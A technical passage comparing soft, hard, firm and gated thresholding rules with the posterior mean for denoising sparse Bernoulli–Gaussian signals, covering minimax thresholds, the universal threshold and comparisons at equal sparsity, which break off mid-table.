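For ε = 0.1, soft thresholding's limit is 0.329 and the optimal limit is 0.1. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) shows that the optimal limit equals the slab's weight for any slab with a density, not only a Gaussian one, and that soft thresholding's limit depends only on the share of nonzero values. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) notes that M is also the largest MSE the rule can have on any equally sparse signal, so a very strong signal is its worst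 case.

If the signal cannot be negative, a one-sided soft threshold lets through half as much noise on zeros. With the best threshold, 1.16, the limit at ε = 0.05 falls to 0.167. That is still more than three times the optimal limit, which stays at 0.05.

### A signal with only three values

The gap can be much wider when the nonzero entries take only a few possible values. Montanari plots both errors against the noise variance for his signal of −1, 0 and +1 with ε = 0.1, using a soft threshold of 1.1402σ. The posterior mean has the lower error throughout, and its error falls much faster as the noise decreases. At σ = 0.3, the MSEs work out to 0.029 for soft thresholding and 0.024 for the posterior mean. At σ = 0.2, they are 0.013 and 0.0035.

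As the noise shrinks, soft thresholding's MSE divided by σ² tends to 0.329, the same limit as before, while the posterior mean's tends to zero. Once the noise is small compared with the distance between the possible values, the reading almost always identifies the right one, so the posterior mean is nearly exact. With a Gaussian slab, the reading never determines the exact value, so an error of about σ² remains for each nonzero value. *A Comprehensive Study on Ziv-Zakai Lower Bounds on the MMSE* (2024) states more generally that, as the noise shrinks, the minimum error falls in proportion to the noise variance for continuous signals and much faster for discrete ones.

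Montanari attributes the gap to using a rule that works uniformly well over all sparse signals instead of one designed for the signal at hand, but this is only part of the explanation. At σ = 0.2 the nonzero values lie five noise standard deviations from zero, and 1.14σ is very nearly the best soft threshold for this signal. Knowing the signal exactly would therefore help very little as long as the rule still has to subtract its threshold.

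### When errors feed back into the readings

Soft thresholding loses more accuracy in problems where errors in the other estimates add to the noise in each reading. One example is compressed sensing, which recovers n sparse numbers from fewer than n random mixtures of them. In the limit of many unknowns, methods that estimate the numbers by repeated scalar denoising face an effective noise variance of (σ² + D)/R, where D is the MSE per unknown and R is the number of measurements per unknown. A less accurate denoiser increases D, which makes the readings it has to denoise noisier.

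If the denoiser's MSE is M times its noise variance, then D = M(σ² + D)/R, which gives

D = σ² M/(R − M).

With ε = 0.1 and R = 0.5, soft thresholding has M = 0.329 and D of about 1.92σ², while the optimal denoiser has M = 0.1 and D = 0.25σ². Soft thresholding's error is 3.3 times the optimal error in the scalar problem, as measured by M, but nearly 8 times as measured by D. As R falls to 0.329, the formula for soft thresholding diverges, whereas the optimal method works down to R = 0.1. Wu and Verdú obtain both formulas in the low-noise limit, although their formula for the optimal method relies on a heuristic from statistical physics.

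In the simulations of *A Simple Derivation of AMP and its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation* (2019), soft thresholding at 1.14 noise standard deviations gives larger errors than the posterior mean when each is used inside an iterative algorithm. The algorithm in *Learning optimal nonlinearities for iterative thresholding algorithms* (2015) learns the shape of its scalar rule from Bernoulli–Gaussian examples instead of using a soft threshold. In simulations, the learned rule recovers the signals significantly better than the LASSO, and at higher measurement rates it comes within about 1 dB (a factor of 1.26 in squared error) of a nearly optimal method.

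### Multiplying by a gain afterwards

A common repair is to multiply the soft-thresholded value by a constant c. The threshold can then control the false alarms while c makes up for the shrinkage. Expanding the square gives

E[(cη(Y) − X)²] = c²E[η(Y)²] − 2cE[Xη(Y)] + E[X²],

which is smallest at

c = E[Xη(Y)] / E[η(Y)²].

For the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with σ = 1, the numerator is εs²P, where P is the probability that a nonzero value passes the threshold. The denominator is (1 − ε)A(λ) + ε(1 + s²)A(λ/√(1 + s²)), where A is the same function as before. When the signal's distribution is unknown, Stein's lemma gives the numerator as E[Yη(Y)] − P(|Y| > λ), which can be estimated from the readings. Hagiwara's printed formula for a common gain has a plus sign before the noise term, but minimising the risk formula just before it gives a minus sign. The elastic net, a relative of the LASSO, also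 multiplies the soft-thresholded value by a constant, but its constant is below 1, so it adds shrinkage.

At s = 10 and λ = 1.46, the best gain is 1.10, which lowers the MSE from 0.185 to 0.147. Because the gain offsets part of the subtraction, the threshold can be higher. The best combination is a threshold of about 1.8 and a gain of 1.135, which gives an MSE of 0.133. At s = 3, the best threshold rises from 1.66 to 1.95 with a gain of 1.34, and the MSE falls from 0.139 to 0.125.

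The least-squares gain c makes the errors, weighted by the size of the estimate, average to zero, so overestimates of large values balance underestimates of smaller ones. A large true value x produces an average estimate of c(x − λ), which equals x only at x = cλ/(c − 1), or about 15 in the s = 10 example. About 87% of nonzero values are smaller than that and are still underestimated on average, while the rest are overestimated.

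| Reading, s = 10 | Soft at 1.46 | Soft at 1.8, gain 1.135 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 18.5 | 20.7 | 19.8 |

A reading of 4 gets no benefit from the gain, because the higher threshold removes what the multiplication adds. But with the threshold at 1.8, the gain raises the average magnitude of the estimates for nonzero values from 6.3 to 7.2, closer to the true average of 8.0. A larger gain could close the remaining difference, but it would also amplify the false alarms and the largest values, which would raise the MSE.

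Multiplying the soft-thresholded value by a gain that depends on the reading y undoes the subtraction exactly. Hagiwara writes this gain as 1/(1 − λ/|y|), where λ is the threshold. It is 2 for a reading at twice the threshold and 1.11 at ten times the threshold. Applying it turns soft thresholding into hard thresholding. The gain can be expanded as 1 + λ/|y| + (λ/|y|)² + …, and keeping only the first few terms gives rules between soft and hard thresholding. Keeping only 1 + λ/|y| gives the non-negative garrote, an older rule that returns y − λ²/y above the threshold. With λ = 2, the garrote subtracts 0.8 from a reading of 5 and 0.4 from a reading of 10.

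| Rule, at its best setting | MSE, s = 3 | MSE, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold | 0.139 | 0.185 |
| Soft threshold with constant gain | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| Non-negative garrote | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| Posterior mean | 0.118 | 0.095 |

At s = 10, the constant gain removes a little over half of soft thresholding's excess error, and the garrote removes about 84% of it with one fewer parameter. The difference is much smaller at s = 3, where the optimal rule shrinks large readings by a tenth, so either rule has less unwanted shrinkage to undo.

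## Which threshold is safest when the size of the signal is unknown?

The best soft threshold depends on s, which is often unknown. It is 1.66 for s = 3 and 1.46 for s = 10. We may know roughly how rare nonzero values are without knowing how large they are or whether they follow a Gaussian distribution. A cautious choice is then the threshold with the smallest worst-case error across possible signals.

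### A game against the worst signal

We again set σ = 1, so thresholds and signal values are in units of the noise standard deviation. Let F(ε) be the class of all distributions of X that give zero a probability of at least 1 − ε. F(0.05) contains every signal with at most 5% nonzero values, including Bernoulli–Gaussian signals with any s, signals with heavy-tailed slabs, and signals that take only three values. The nonzero values can be arbitrarily large.

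Decision theory treats the choice as a game. One player picks a threshold τ. An imaginary opponent, whom statisticians call Nature, sees τ and picks the signal in F(ε) with the highest MSE. The minimax threshold τ(ε) keeps that highest MSE as low as possible:

M(ε) = min over τ of [max over signals in F(ε) of the MSE].

Choosing the threshold for the worst case is pessimistic, because real signals aren't designed to maximize the estimator's error. But it guarantees that if at most a share ε of the values is nonzero, the MSE is at most M(ε)σ², whatever else is true of the signal.

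### Soft thresholding's worst case

Hold the true value at x and let r(x) be the MSE of soft thresholding at τ. When the reading falls within τ of zero, the estimate is 0 and the squared error is x². For larger readings the error is Z − τ or Z + τ, neither of which depends on x. The two kinds of error agree exactly at the threshold, so readings that cross it as x changes contribute nothing to the derivative, and

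r′(x) = 2x · P(|x + Z| ≤ τ).

This is positive for every positive x. The error therefore grows with the size of the true value, from A(τ), the noise let through on a true zero, up towards 1 + τ². Nature does best by using the whole allowance ε and making every nonzero value as large as possible, which gives

ε(1 + τ²) + (1 − ε)A(τ).

Soft thresholding's error approaches this value as a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal gets stronger, but no finite signal reaches it. In their paper on noise sensitivity, Donoho and colleagues write the worst signal as a distribution with probability ε/2 at each of +∞ and −∞. They also show that much smaller, finite values give nearly the same error. The table gives the error at τ = 1.40 when 5% of the signal's values equal x or −x.

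| True value x | Error r(x) | MSE with 5% of values at ±x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 0.203 |
| ∞ | 2.96 | 0.204 |

Values of ±3.3 already produce 98% of the worst-case MSE, so the guarantee is not driven by absurdly large signals.

The worst signal for soft thresholding is also very easy for the posterior mean, as with Montanari's three-valued signal at low noise. It is the worst because soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount, and an estimator that could adapt to the signal would avoid that error.

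### The minimax threshold

Suppose we raise τ slightly. On very large values the squared bias τ² grows at the rate 2τ. On zeros, the noise let through falls at the rate 4[φ(τ) − τΦ(−τ)], where the bracket is the average amount by which Z exceeds τ, counted as 0 when it does not. At the minimax threshold these rates balance once we weight them by ε and 1 − ε:

ετ = 2(1 − ε)[φ(τ) − τΦ(−τ)].

For ε = 0.05, both sides of the equation equal 0.070 at τ = 1.40, and the worst-case MSE is 0.204. For ε = 0.1, the solution is τ = 1.14, with a worst-case MSE of 0.329.

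The equation has no closed solution for τ, but it is easy to solve for ε. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, write the whole curve in terms of τ:

ε = [2φ(τ) − 2τΦ(−τ)]/D and M = 2φ(τ)/D, where D = τ + 2φ(τ) − 2τΦ(−τ).

Choosing a value of τ gives the sparsity for which it is the safest threshold, together with its guarantee.

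As ε goes to 0, τ(ε) behaves like √(2 log(1/ε)). For a large threshold, the average excess of the noise is roughly φ(τ)/τ², and the balance equation becomes ε ≈ 2φ(τ)/τ³. Taking logarithms gives

log(1/ε) ≈ τ²/2 + 3 log τ + 0.23.

The first term eventually dominates, which produces the limit, but 3 log τ becomes negligible by comparison only very slowly. At ε = 0.05, the limiting formula gives a threshold of 2.45 instead of the correct 1.40. Even with one nonzero value in a million, it gives 5.3 instead of 4.3. The formula describes how the threshold grows as nonzero values become rarer, but it is a poor way to set one.

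A rough guess at ε, the share of nonzero values, is usually good enough. If the true ε is 0.10, using the threshold for ε = 0.05 (τ = 1.40) gives a worst-case MSE of 0.349 instead of 0.329. If the true ε is 0.05, using the threshold for ε = 0.10 (τ = 1.14) gives 0.219 instead of 0.204. The worst-case MSE rises more when the guess is further off, reaching 0.252 if the threshold for ε = 0.01 (τ = 1.95) is used when the true ε is 0.05.

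### When the signal is known to be non-negative

If X is never negative, the one-sided soft threshold halves the noise on zeros and leaves the worst-case error on large values at 1 + τ², so the balance equation loses its factor of 2:

ετ = (1 − ε)[φ(τ) − τΦ(−τ)].

For ε = 0.1, knowing the sign of the signal lowers the safest threshold τ from 1.14 to 0.90 and the worst-case MSE from 0.329 to 0.265.

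| ε | Two-sided τ | Worst-case MSE | One-sided τ | Worst-case MSE | √(2 log(1/ε)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 0.061 | 1.72 | 0.052 | 3.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.204 | 1.16 | 0.167 | 2.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.329 | 0.90 | 0.265 | 2.15 |

Comparing the two balance equations shows that knowing the sign has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the odds that a value is nonzero. The one-sided threshold at ε = 0.05 is therefore almost the same as the two-sided threshold at ε = 0.1.

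With no threshold, max(y, 0) removes half of the noise variance on zeros and leaves large values unchanged. Its worst-case MSE is (1 + ε)/2, which is 0.525 at ε = 0.05. This rule is a ReLU with zero bias, and a bias of −1.16 cuts its worst-case error by two thirds.

### The universal threshold

Donoho and Johnstone proposed a different threshold, √(2 log n) for n readings. It is called the universal threshold because it depends only on n and the noise level. Donoho's guarantee against spurious bumps uses this threshold.

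For n = 1,000, the universal threshold is 3.72. If 950 of the readings are pure noise, the chance that at least one exceeds this threshold in magnitude is about one in six. About 153 of them would exceed the minimax threshold of 1.40. Someone who will examine every surviving value and wants to avoid false ones has good reason to prefer the universal threshold.

Soft thresholding at 3.72 also subtracts 3.72 from the magnitude of every reading it keeps. At ε = 0.05 its worst-case MSE is 0.741, more than three and a half times the minimax value. The universal threshold rises with the number of readings, so the worst-case MSE grows even if the signal stays the same. With a million readings the threshold is 5.26 and the worst-case MSE is 1.43, which is worse than leaving every reading untouched.

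Setting ε = 1/n in the limit √(2 log(1/ε)) gives the universal threshold, so it suits a signal with about one nonzero value among its n entries. Johnstone and Silverman illustrate this with signals of 10,000 entries, of which between 5 and all 10,000 were nonzero and drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. Hard thresholding at the universal threshold worked best for the sparsest signals, and no thresholding worked best when every value was nonzero. They call the results "disastrous" when a threshold meant for one extreme is used on the other.

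### Do other rules have better guarantees?

Hard thresholding has a worse guarantee than soft thresholding, even though it leaves large values unchanged and soft thresholding's worst case comes from subtracting a constant from them.

This is partly because hard thresholding keeps noise at full size when it passes the threshold on a true zero. At a threshold of 1.40, its MSE on a true zero is 0.58, about ten times the 0.059 of soft thresholding. Reducing this error requires a much higher threshold, and the minimax choice at ε = 0.05 is about 2.7. The worst-case nonzero values are then just below the threshold, at about ±2.65. Hard thresholding sets these to 0 slightly more than half the time, with a squared error of about 7 each time, and the average squared error per nonzero value is 4.15. The zeros contribute 0.060 to the MSE and the nonzero values 0.208, for a total of 0.268.

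The same rule has an MSE of only 0.110 on very large values, about half of soft thresholding's 0.204. Its MSE is highest for values near its threshold, and the minimax criterion depends only on that maximum.

Firm thresholding, which Gao and Bruce introduced in the 1990s, tries to avoid both problems. It has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. Readings smaller in size than τ₁ become 0, readings larger than τ₂ stay as they are, and a positive reading in between becomes

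(y − τ₁) · τ₂/(τ₂ − τ₁),

with the mirror image for negative readings. With τ₁ = 2 and τ₂ = 4, a reading of 2.5 becomes 1, a reading of 3 becomes 2, and a reading of 5 stays 5. The rule has no jump, unlike hard thresholding, and does not shrink large values, unlike soft thresholding. Moving τ₂ up to infinity turns it into soft thresholding, and moving it down to τ₁ turns it into hard thresholding.

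Donoho and colleagues computed the minimax MSE for each of the three rules at its best thresholds, and for the best rule of any shape. They needed these numbers because a denoiser's minimax MSE determines how many measurements a message-passing algorithm requires when it uses that denoiser.

| ε | Hard | Soft | Firm | Any rule | Soft ÷ any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0729 | 0.0612 | 0.0552 | 0.0533 | 1.15 |
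| 0.05 | 0.2676 | 0.2039 | 0.1921 | 0.1841 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.4497 | 0.3288 | 0.3165 | 0.3025 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.8141 | 0.5829 | 0.5763 | 0.5516 | 1.06 |

Firm thresholding beats soft thresholding at every sparsity level in the table, which Donoho and colleagues take as support for the complaint that soft thresholding shrinks large values too much. The gain is modest, however, at 6% for ε = 0.05 and about 1% for ε = 0.25. Once a rule stops shrinking large values, the worst-case signal has moderate nonzero values instead, which are hard to tell from noise and lead to large errors under every rule.

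For ε above 1/3, firm and soft thresholding have nearly the same guarantees. Donoho and colleagues leave open whether the best upper threshold for firm thresholding is infinite in this range, which would make the two rules identical.

### The best guarantee of any rule

The "any rule" column comes from a game in which the player may choose any function of the reading. By a minimax theorem, the value of this game is the same if Nature chooses its signal first and the player responds with the best rule for it. The best rule for a known signal is the posterior mean, so the value of the game is the largest minimum MSE among signals in F(ε). Statisticians call the signal with this largest minimum the least-favourable prior, and its posterior mean is the minimax rule.

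Two results from the Bernoulli–Gaussian analysis show which signal Nature should look for. By Tweedie's formula, with σ = 1, the posterior mean differs from the reading by the slope of log p, where p is the density of the readings. Applying the excess-MSE identity to the rule that returns the reading, which has an MSE of 1, then gives

minimum MSE = 1 − E[((log p)′(Y))²].

The average on the right is the Fisher information of the readings. Pure noise has a Fisher information of 1 and a minimum MSE of 0, since the signal is always zero. The worst-case signal distribution therefore makes the log density of the readings as flat as possible on average, while at least 95% of the readings are still noise around zero.

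Bickel and Collins proved that the least-favourable prior puts its probability on separate points rather than spreading it over a smooth slab. Mallows conjectured that these points are equally spaced, at 0, ±c, ±2c and so on, and that each step outward multiplies the probability by the same factor λ below 1. Johnstone (1994), in *On Minimax Estimation of a Sparse Normal Mean Vector*, studied the closely related problem for non-negative signals. He judged the conjecture unlikely to be exactly true at any finite ε, but confirmed it in the limit of small ε, to the accuracy of his expansion of the minimax error. His numerical work suggested that the expansion is accurate up to about ε = 0.05.

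A prior of this kind resembles a Laplace distribution concentrated at separate points. Far from zero, the density p of the readings falls by the factor λ over each distance c, so the slope of log p averages −log(1/λ)/c. If Mallows' form is right in the tail, the safest rule also subtracts a constant amount on average from large readings, as the posterior mean does with a Laplace slab. Unlike in soft thresholding, this amount does not also have to be the cut-off for small readings.

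Donoho and colleagues computed the minimax values without relying on the conjecture. They searched for the prior with the smallest Fisher information, letting the points near zero and their probabilities vary freely and imposing equal spacing only far out. The value of the game is at least the minimum MSE under any prior, because Nature could choose that prior, and at most the worst-case MSE of any rule, because the player could choose that rule. For the prior they found and its posterior mean, these two limits were both 0.1841 at ε = 0.05 and differed by at most 0.0001 at other sparsity levels.

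As the signal becomes extremely sparse (ε → 0), the ratio of soft thresholding's minimax MSE to that of the best rule tends to 1, and both behave like 2ε log(1/ε). Donoho and colleagues conclude that more general rules offer no improvement in this limit.

Their numbers are still far from that limit. The ratio rises from 1.06 at ε = 0.25 to 1.15 at ε = 0.01, so over this range soft thresholding falls further behind in relative terms as the signal becomes sparser. The ratio must start to fall at some smaller ε. Johnstone found that for non-negative signals the best soft threshold matches the minimax error in the leading term of the expansion but not in the next one. Because the logarithmic corrections to these thresholds fade so slowly, the next term can matter at any sparsity level that occurs in practice.

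### What the guarantee means for a known signal

A soft threshold of 1.40 has an MSE of at most 0.204 on every signal with at most 5% nonzero values. No rule has a worst-case MSE below 0.184 on these signals, so this threshold is within about 11% of the best possible worst case. But for the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with s = 10, even the best soft threshold has nearly twice the minimum MSE.

Both statements are correct because they compare different things. The 11% figure compares the worst case of soft thresholding with the worst case of the minimax rule. Soft thresholding does worst on very large values, while the minimax rule does worst on the least-favourable prior, whose nonzero values are mixed in size to be hard for any rule. A Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with s = 10 is neither of these worst cases, and someone who knows the signal has this form can reach 0.095.

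| Signal, ε = 0.05 | Soft at 1.40 | Best soft threshold | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.118 |
| s = 10 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.095 |

The table shows that with soft thresholding, using the minimax threshold because s is unknown increases the loss by about 6% at s = 3 and by almost nothing at s = 10. The loss that remains at s = 10 comes from the rule's shape, and no choice of threshold can remove it.

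The guarantee holds only if at most a fraction ε of the values are nonzero and the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ. If the true σ is twice the assumed one, a threshold set at 1.40 assumed standard deviations is only 0.7 true standard deviations from zero, and nearly half of the pure-noise readings pass.

### Letting the readings choose the threshold

Many readings from the same source contain information about ε and the size of the nonzero values, even if nobody knew either in advance. Johnstone and Silverman use this information without assuming that their model of the signal is correct.

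Their method starts from a spike at zero with weight 1 − w and a fixed heavy-tailed slab, such as a Laplace distribution, with weight w. Let g be the density of a reading whose value comes from the slab. The method picks the w that makes the observed readings most probable, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − w)φ(yᵢ) + w g(yᵢ)].

The derivative of this sum decreases as w increases, so the maximum is easy to find. For any w, the posterior median is zero for readings of size up to a threshold t(w), which falls as w rises. When nearly all readings look like noise, the fitted w is small and the threshold is high, but more large readings raise w and lower the threshold. The universal threshold √(2 log n) is the upper limit on t(w).

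The user can then apply t(w) with the posterior median, or with soft or hard thresholding. Johnstone and Silverman prove two properties of any thresholding rule that never moves a reading by more than the threshold plus a constant. First, the rule's average squared error stays bounded over all signals, including ones that are not sparse at all. Second, when only a small share η of a signal's values are nonzero, the rule's worst-case error stays within a constant factor of 2η log(1/η), the best possible rate, provided η is at least about (log n)²/n. For n = 1,000 that limit is 0.048, so the running example barely qualifies. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it gives no number to compare with 0.204.

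Their simulations with 50 equal nonzero values among 1,000 numbers do. The table gives the squared error per number, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Value 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior median, fitted to the readings | 0.214 | 0.156 | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| Hard threshold at the same fitted t(w) | 0.273 | 0.189 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Soft threshold chosen by Stein's risk estimate | 0.202 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
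| Soft threshold at √(2 log n) | 0.417 | 0.620 | 0.720 | 0.746 |
| Hard threshold at √(2 log n) | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.163 | 0.052 |

The row for Stein's estimate shows the best error soft thresholding can reach when its threshold is chosen from the readings. That error stays near 0.204, the minimax value for 5% nonzero values, at every signal strength. The fitted posterior median does slightly worse when the nonzero values equal 3 but has about a third of the error when they equal 7. It improves on soft thresholding there because it has a different shape, in which the shrinkage of large readings depends on the fitted slab and not on the threshold.

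Hard thresholding at the universal threshold is the best method in the table for values of 7 and one of the worst for values of 3, where it sets most of the nonzero values to 0. The universal threshold also adapts poorly to denser signals. With 500 nonzero values of size 7, soft thresholding at this threshold has an error of 7.4 per number, over seven times the error of leaving the readings unchanged, while the fitted posterior median has an error of 0.66.

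Johnstone and Silverman also tested a rule that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the values kept. The rule sorts the readings by size and compares each with a cut-off that depends on its rank and on a target rate q. With q = 0.01, its error is 0.055 on values of 7, lower than the fitted posterior median's, but 0.392 on values of 3, almost twice the median's error. With q = 0.4, its error on values of 7 rises to 0.254. The user has to choose q, and the best choice depends on the size of the nonzero values, which is unknown.

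## When is hard thresholding better than soft thresholding?

Hard thresholding has a larger worst-case MSE than soft thresholding over all signals with at most 5% nonzero values. For a known Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with ε = 0.05, and with each rule at its own best threshold, soft thresholding has the lower MSE until s reaches about 3.4σ, and hard thresholding does beyond that. Papers on sparse autoencoders usually compare the two rules when both keep the same number of readings, which changes the ranking again.

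### The best hard threshold for a known signal

Hard thresholding returns either 0 or y. By the excess-MSE identity, returning 0 adds m(y)² to the unavoidable error at that reading, and returning y adds (y − m(y))². For a positive reading, keeping y is therefore better exactly when

m(y) > y/2.

Because m(y) = π(y)κy, this is the same as π(y) > 1/(2κ). The inclusion probability rises with the size of the reading, so the best rule of this kind has a single threshold t. Solving for it gives

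t = σ · √( (2/κ) · log[ (1 − ε)/ε · √(s² + σ²)/σ · (s² + σ²)/(s² − σ²) ] ).

At s = 3 and σ = 1, a reading is worth keeping once it has a 55.6% chance of coming from a nonzero value, which happens when the reading reaches 3.10. At s = 10, the required probability is 50.5% and the threshold is 3.26.

If s is at most σ, then κ is at most ½, and a reading y would be worth keeping only if π(y) exceeded 1, which is impossible. With s = σ, the best estimate of a value known to be nonzero is y/2, which is as far from y as it is from 0, so any doubt about whether the value is nonzero makes 0 the better choice. When s is only slightly larger than σ, hard thresholding keeps very few nonzero values. At s = 1.2, the threshold is 4.16 and fewer than 1% of them pass it.

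The best hard threshold falls to about 3.09 near s = 3.5 and then rises slowly, reaching 3.89 at s = 100. It rises because a very wide slab puts little probability near 3, so a reading of that size is more likely to be noise. The best soft threshold only falls as s grows.

### Multiplying the kept values by the Wiener gain

The optimal rule shrinks clear nonzero values by the factor κ, and hard thresholding can copy this by returning κy instead of y. The choice at each reading is then between errors of m(y)² and (κy − m(y))², and κy is better when m(y) > κy/2. The κ cancels, which leaves

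π(y) > ½.

Turek and colleagues compare this rule with the posterior mean. It is a gated linear rule, κ·y·1[|y| > θ]. Its threshold θ has the same formula as t without the last factor, (s² + σ²)/(s² − σ²), so θ exists for every s. At s = 3, θ is 3.02.

A similar rule exists for regression. *Optimal predictive model selection* defines the median probability model as the one containing every variable whose posterior inclusion probability is at least ½, and shows that it is often the best single model for prediction under squared error. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) points out that when the variables are correlated, the best model can depend on their joint inclusion probabilities.

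A constant gain below the Wiener gain lowers the MSE a little further, because some kept readings are pure noise. At s = 3 and θ = 3.02, the best gain is 0.85 instead of the Wiener gain of 0.9, and it lowers the MSE from 0.138 to 0.137.

### Each rule at its own best threshold

| s/σ | Best soft threshold | Best hard threshold | Soft MSE | Hard MSE | Gated linear MSE | Minimum MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
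| 1 | 2.51 | none | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 3.26 | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.10 | 0.139 | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 3.11 | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 3.26 | 0.185 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 3.89 | 0.202 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.058 |

Soft and hard thresholding have equal MSE, about 0.146, at s ≈ 3.4. The gated linear rule overtakes soft thresholding just below s = 3.

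The crossover depends on how rare the nonzero values are. With ε = 0.01, it falls to about s = 2.8 because rarer signals need higher thresholds. A higher threshold makes soft thresholding subtract more from every value it keeps, while hard thresholding still leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

When the signal is weak, many nonzero values lie within two or three noise standard deviations of zero. Soft thresholding gives the ambiguous readings in this range intermediate estimates, much as the posterior mean does, while hard thresholding either sets each one to zero or leaves it unchanged. When the signal is strong, such readings are rare, and most of soft thresholding's error comes from subtracting the threshold from the magnitude of the readings it keeps.

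### Where hard thresholding's remaining error lies

At s = 3, the best hard threshold has an MSE 0.029 above the minimum, which the posterior mean achieves. About 84% of this excess comes from readings between 2 and 4 in absolute value, although only 6% of readings fall in that range. Hard thresholding jumps from 0 to 3.10 at its threshold, while the posterior mean rises smoothly through this range. At a reading of 3.2, for example, hard thresholding returns 3.2 and the posterior mean is 1.80.

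Hard thresholding's lack of proportional shrinkage causes less of its excess error than its jump does. Adding the gain κ removes about 30% of the excess at s = 3 and only 6% at s = 10, where κ is already 0.99. The rest comes from the jump, which the gated linear rule also has.

Turek and colleagues' bound on the ratio of detection error to size error also has a version for the gated rule. The largest possible ratio is 2 log(1/G) if G, again the odds of a nonzero value at a reading of zero, is below about 0.37. In the s = 3 example, the largest ratio is 8.2, reached at the threshold, compared with 4.5 for the posterior mean.

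They also compared the two rules on simulated signals and on a photograph. The simulations used 1,000 signals of 128 × 128 numbers, with ε = 0.1 and signal-to-noise ratios from 1 to 10. The measured errors matched the formulas, and the posterior mean was more accurate. On the photograph, which they split into ten wavelet bands, the posterior mean was slightly more accurate at every noise level. Almost all of the difference came from six middle bands. In the other four, the estimated share of nonzero coefficients was close to 0 or 1, so there was little doubt about which coefficients to keep.

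As the noise becomes small relative to s, hard thresholding's MSE and the minimum MSE both tend to εσ². Hard thresholding is likely to set a nonzero value to zero only if the value lies within about tσ of zero, where t is the threshold in units of σ. For a wide slab, the probability of this is roughly 0.8tσ/s. It tends to zero because t grows only like √(2 log(s/(εσ))), much more slowly than s. At s = 100, hard thresholding's MSE is only 2.5% above the minimum.

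### The same comparison at equal sparsity

At s = 3 the best soft threshold, 1.66, keeps 12.2% of all readings, and the best hard threshold, 3.10, keeps 1.8%. About three quarters of the readings that soft thresholding keeps are pure noise, but most of these are only slightly above the threshold, so it returns them as values close to zero. Hard thresholding at 1.66 would return them at full size.

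Researchers using sparse autoencoders have to interpret every latent that is active on an input, so papers usually compare methods at equal L0, the average number of active latents per input. In the scalar problem, equal L0 means giving both rules the same threshold, as the table does for s = 3.

| Share of readings kept | Common threshold | Soft MSE | Hard MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 1.66 | 0.139 | 0.473 |
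| 5.0% | 2.21 | 0.162 | 0.253 |
| 3.2% | 2.52 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 1.8% | 3.10 | 0.235 | 0.147 |

Hard thresholding is clearly better at a limit of 1.8%, even though soft thresholding has the lower MSE when each rule uses its best threshold. The 1.8% limit forces soft thresholding to use a threshold of 3.1, nearly twice its best value, and to subtract that amount from everything it keeps. At 12.2%, hard thresholding is the one far from its best threshold, and it lets through a lot of noise.

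An output of 0.01 adds as much to L0, the count of kept readings, as an output of 5. Soft thresholding produces many small outputs, which raise its L0 but barely affect its MSE. If only the error matters, each rule should use its own best threshold. If a low count matters too, the rules should be compared at equal sparsity. The result of that comparison depends on the chosen level of sparsity, so a lower MSE at one L0 doesn't show that a rule is closer to the optimal curve in general.

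At 1.8%, multiplying soft thresholding's output by the best constant, 1.86, lowers its MSE from 0.235 to 0.176, which closes two thirds of the gap to hard thresholding. A comparison that allows this rescaling is therefore a fairer measure of how much the shape of the rule matters.

At s = 10, the best soft threshold gives an even less sparse solution. If both rules keep 5% of readings, which is the true share of nonzero values, the MSE is 0.155 for hard thresholding and 0.315 for soft thresholding.

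### Worst cases with a limited signal strength

In classical minimax theory, soft and hard thresholding perform equally well to leading order when nonzero values are very rare. As ε tends to 0, both rules with threshold σ√(2 log(1/ε)) have a worst-case MSE that behaves like 2σ²ε log(1/ε), the best possible rate and constant. Guo, Weng and Maleki (2022), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics*, argue that this result hides large differences in practice. The classical worst case is taken over nonzero values of any size, so the result describes one difficult signal strength and doesn't show how the ranking changes with the noise.

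They also limit the signal's strength. At most a fraction ε of its values can be nonzero, and the mean square of those nonzero values can be at most μ²σ², so μ acts as the signal-to-noise ratio. They let ε tend to 0 and consider three ranges of μ, defined by comparing it with √(log(1/ε)). This comparison matters because there are typically about 1/ε pure-noise readings for each nonzero value, and the largest of them is about σ√(2 log(1/ε)).

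Guo and colleagues also calculate the worst-case error more precisely than the classical theory does. In the first two ranges, always estimating 0 has a worst-case error of εμ², in units of σ², which is already optimal to leading order. To distinguish the rules, they calculate how far each one can reduce the worst-case error below εμ².

| Signal strength | Best or nearly best rule | What the other rules do |
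|---|---|---|
| Low: μ → 0 | Multiply every reading by one factor below 1 | Soft thresholding saves a negligible amount, hard thresholding nothing |
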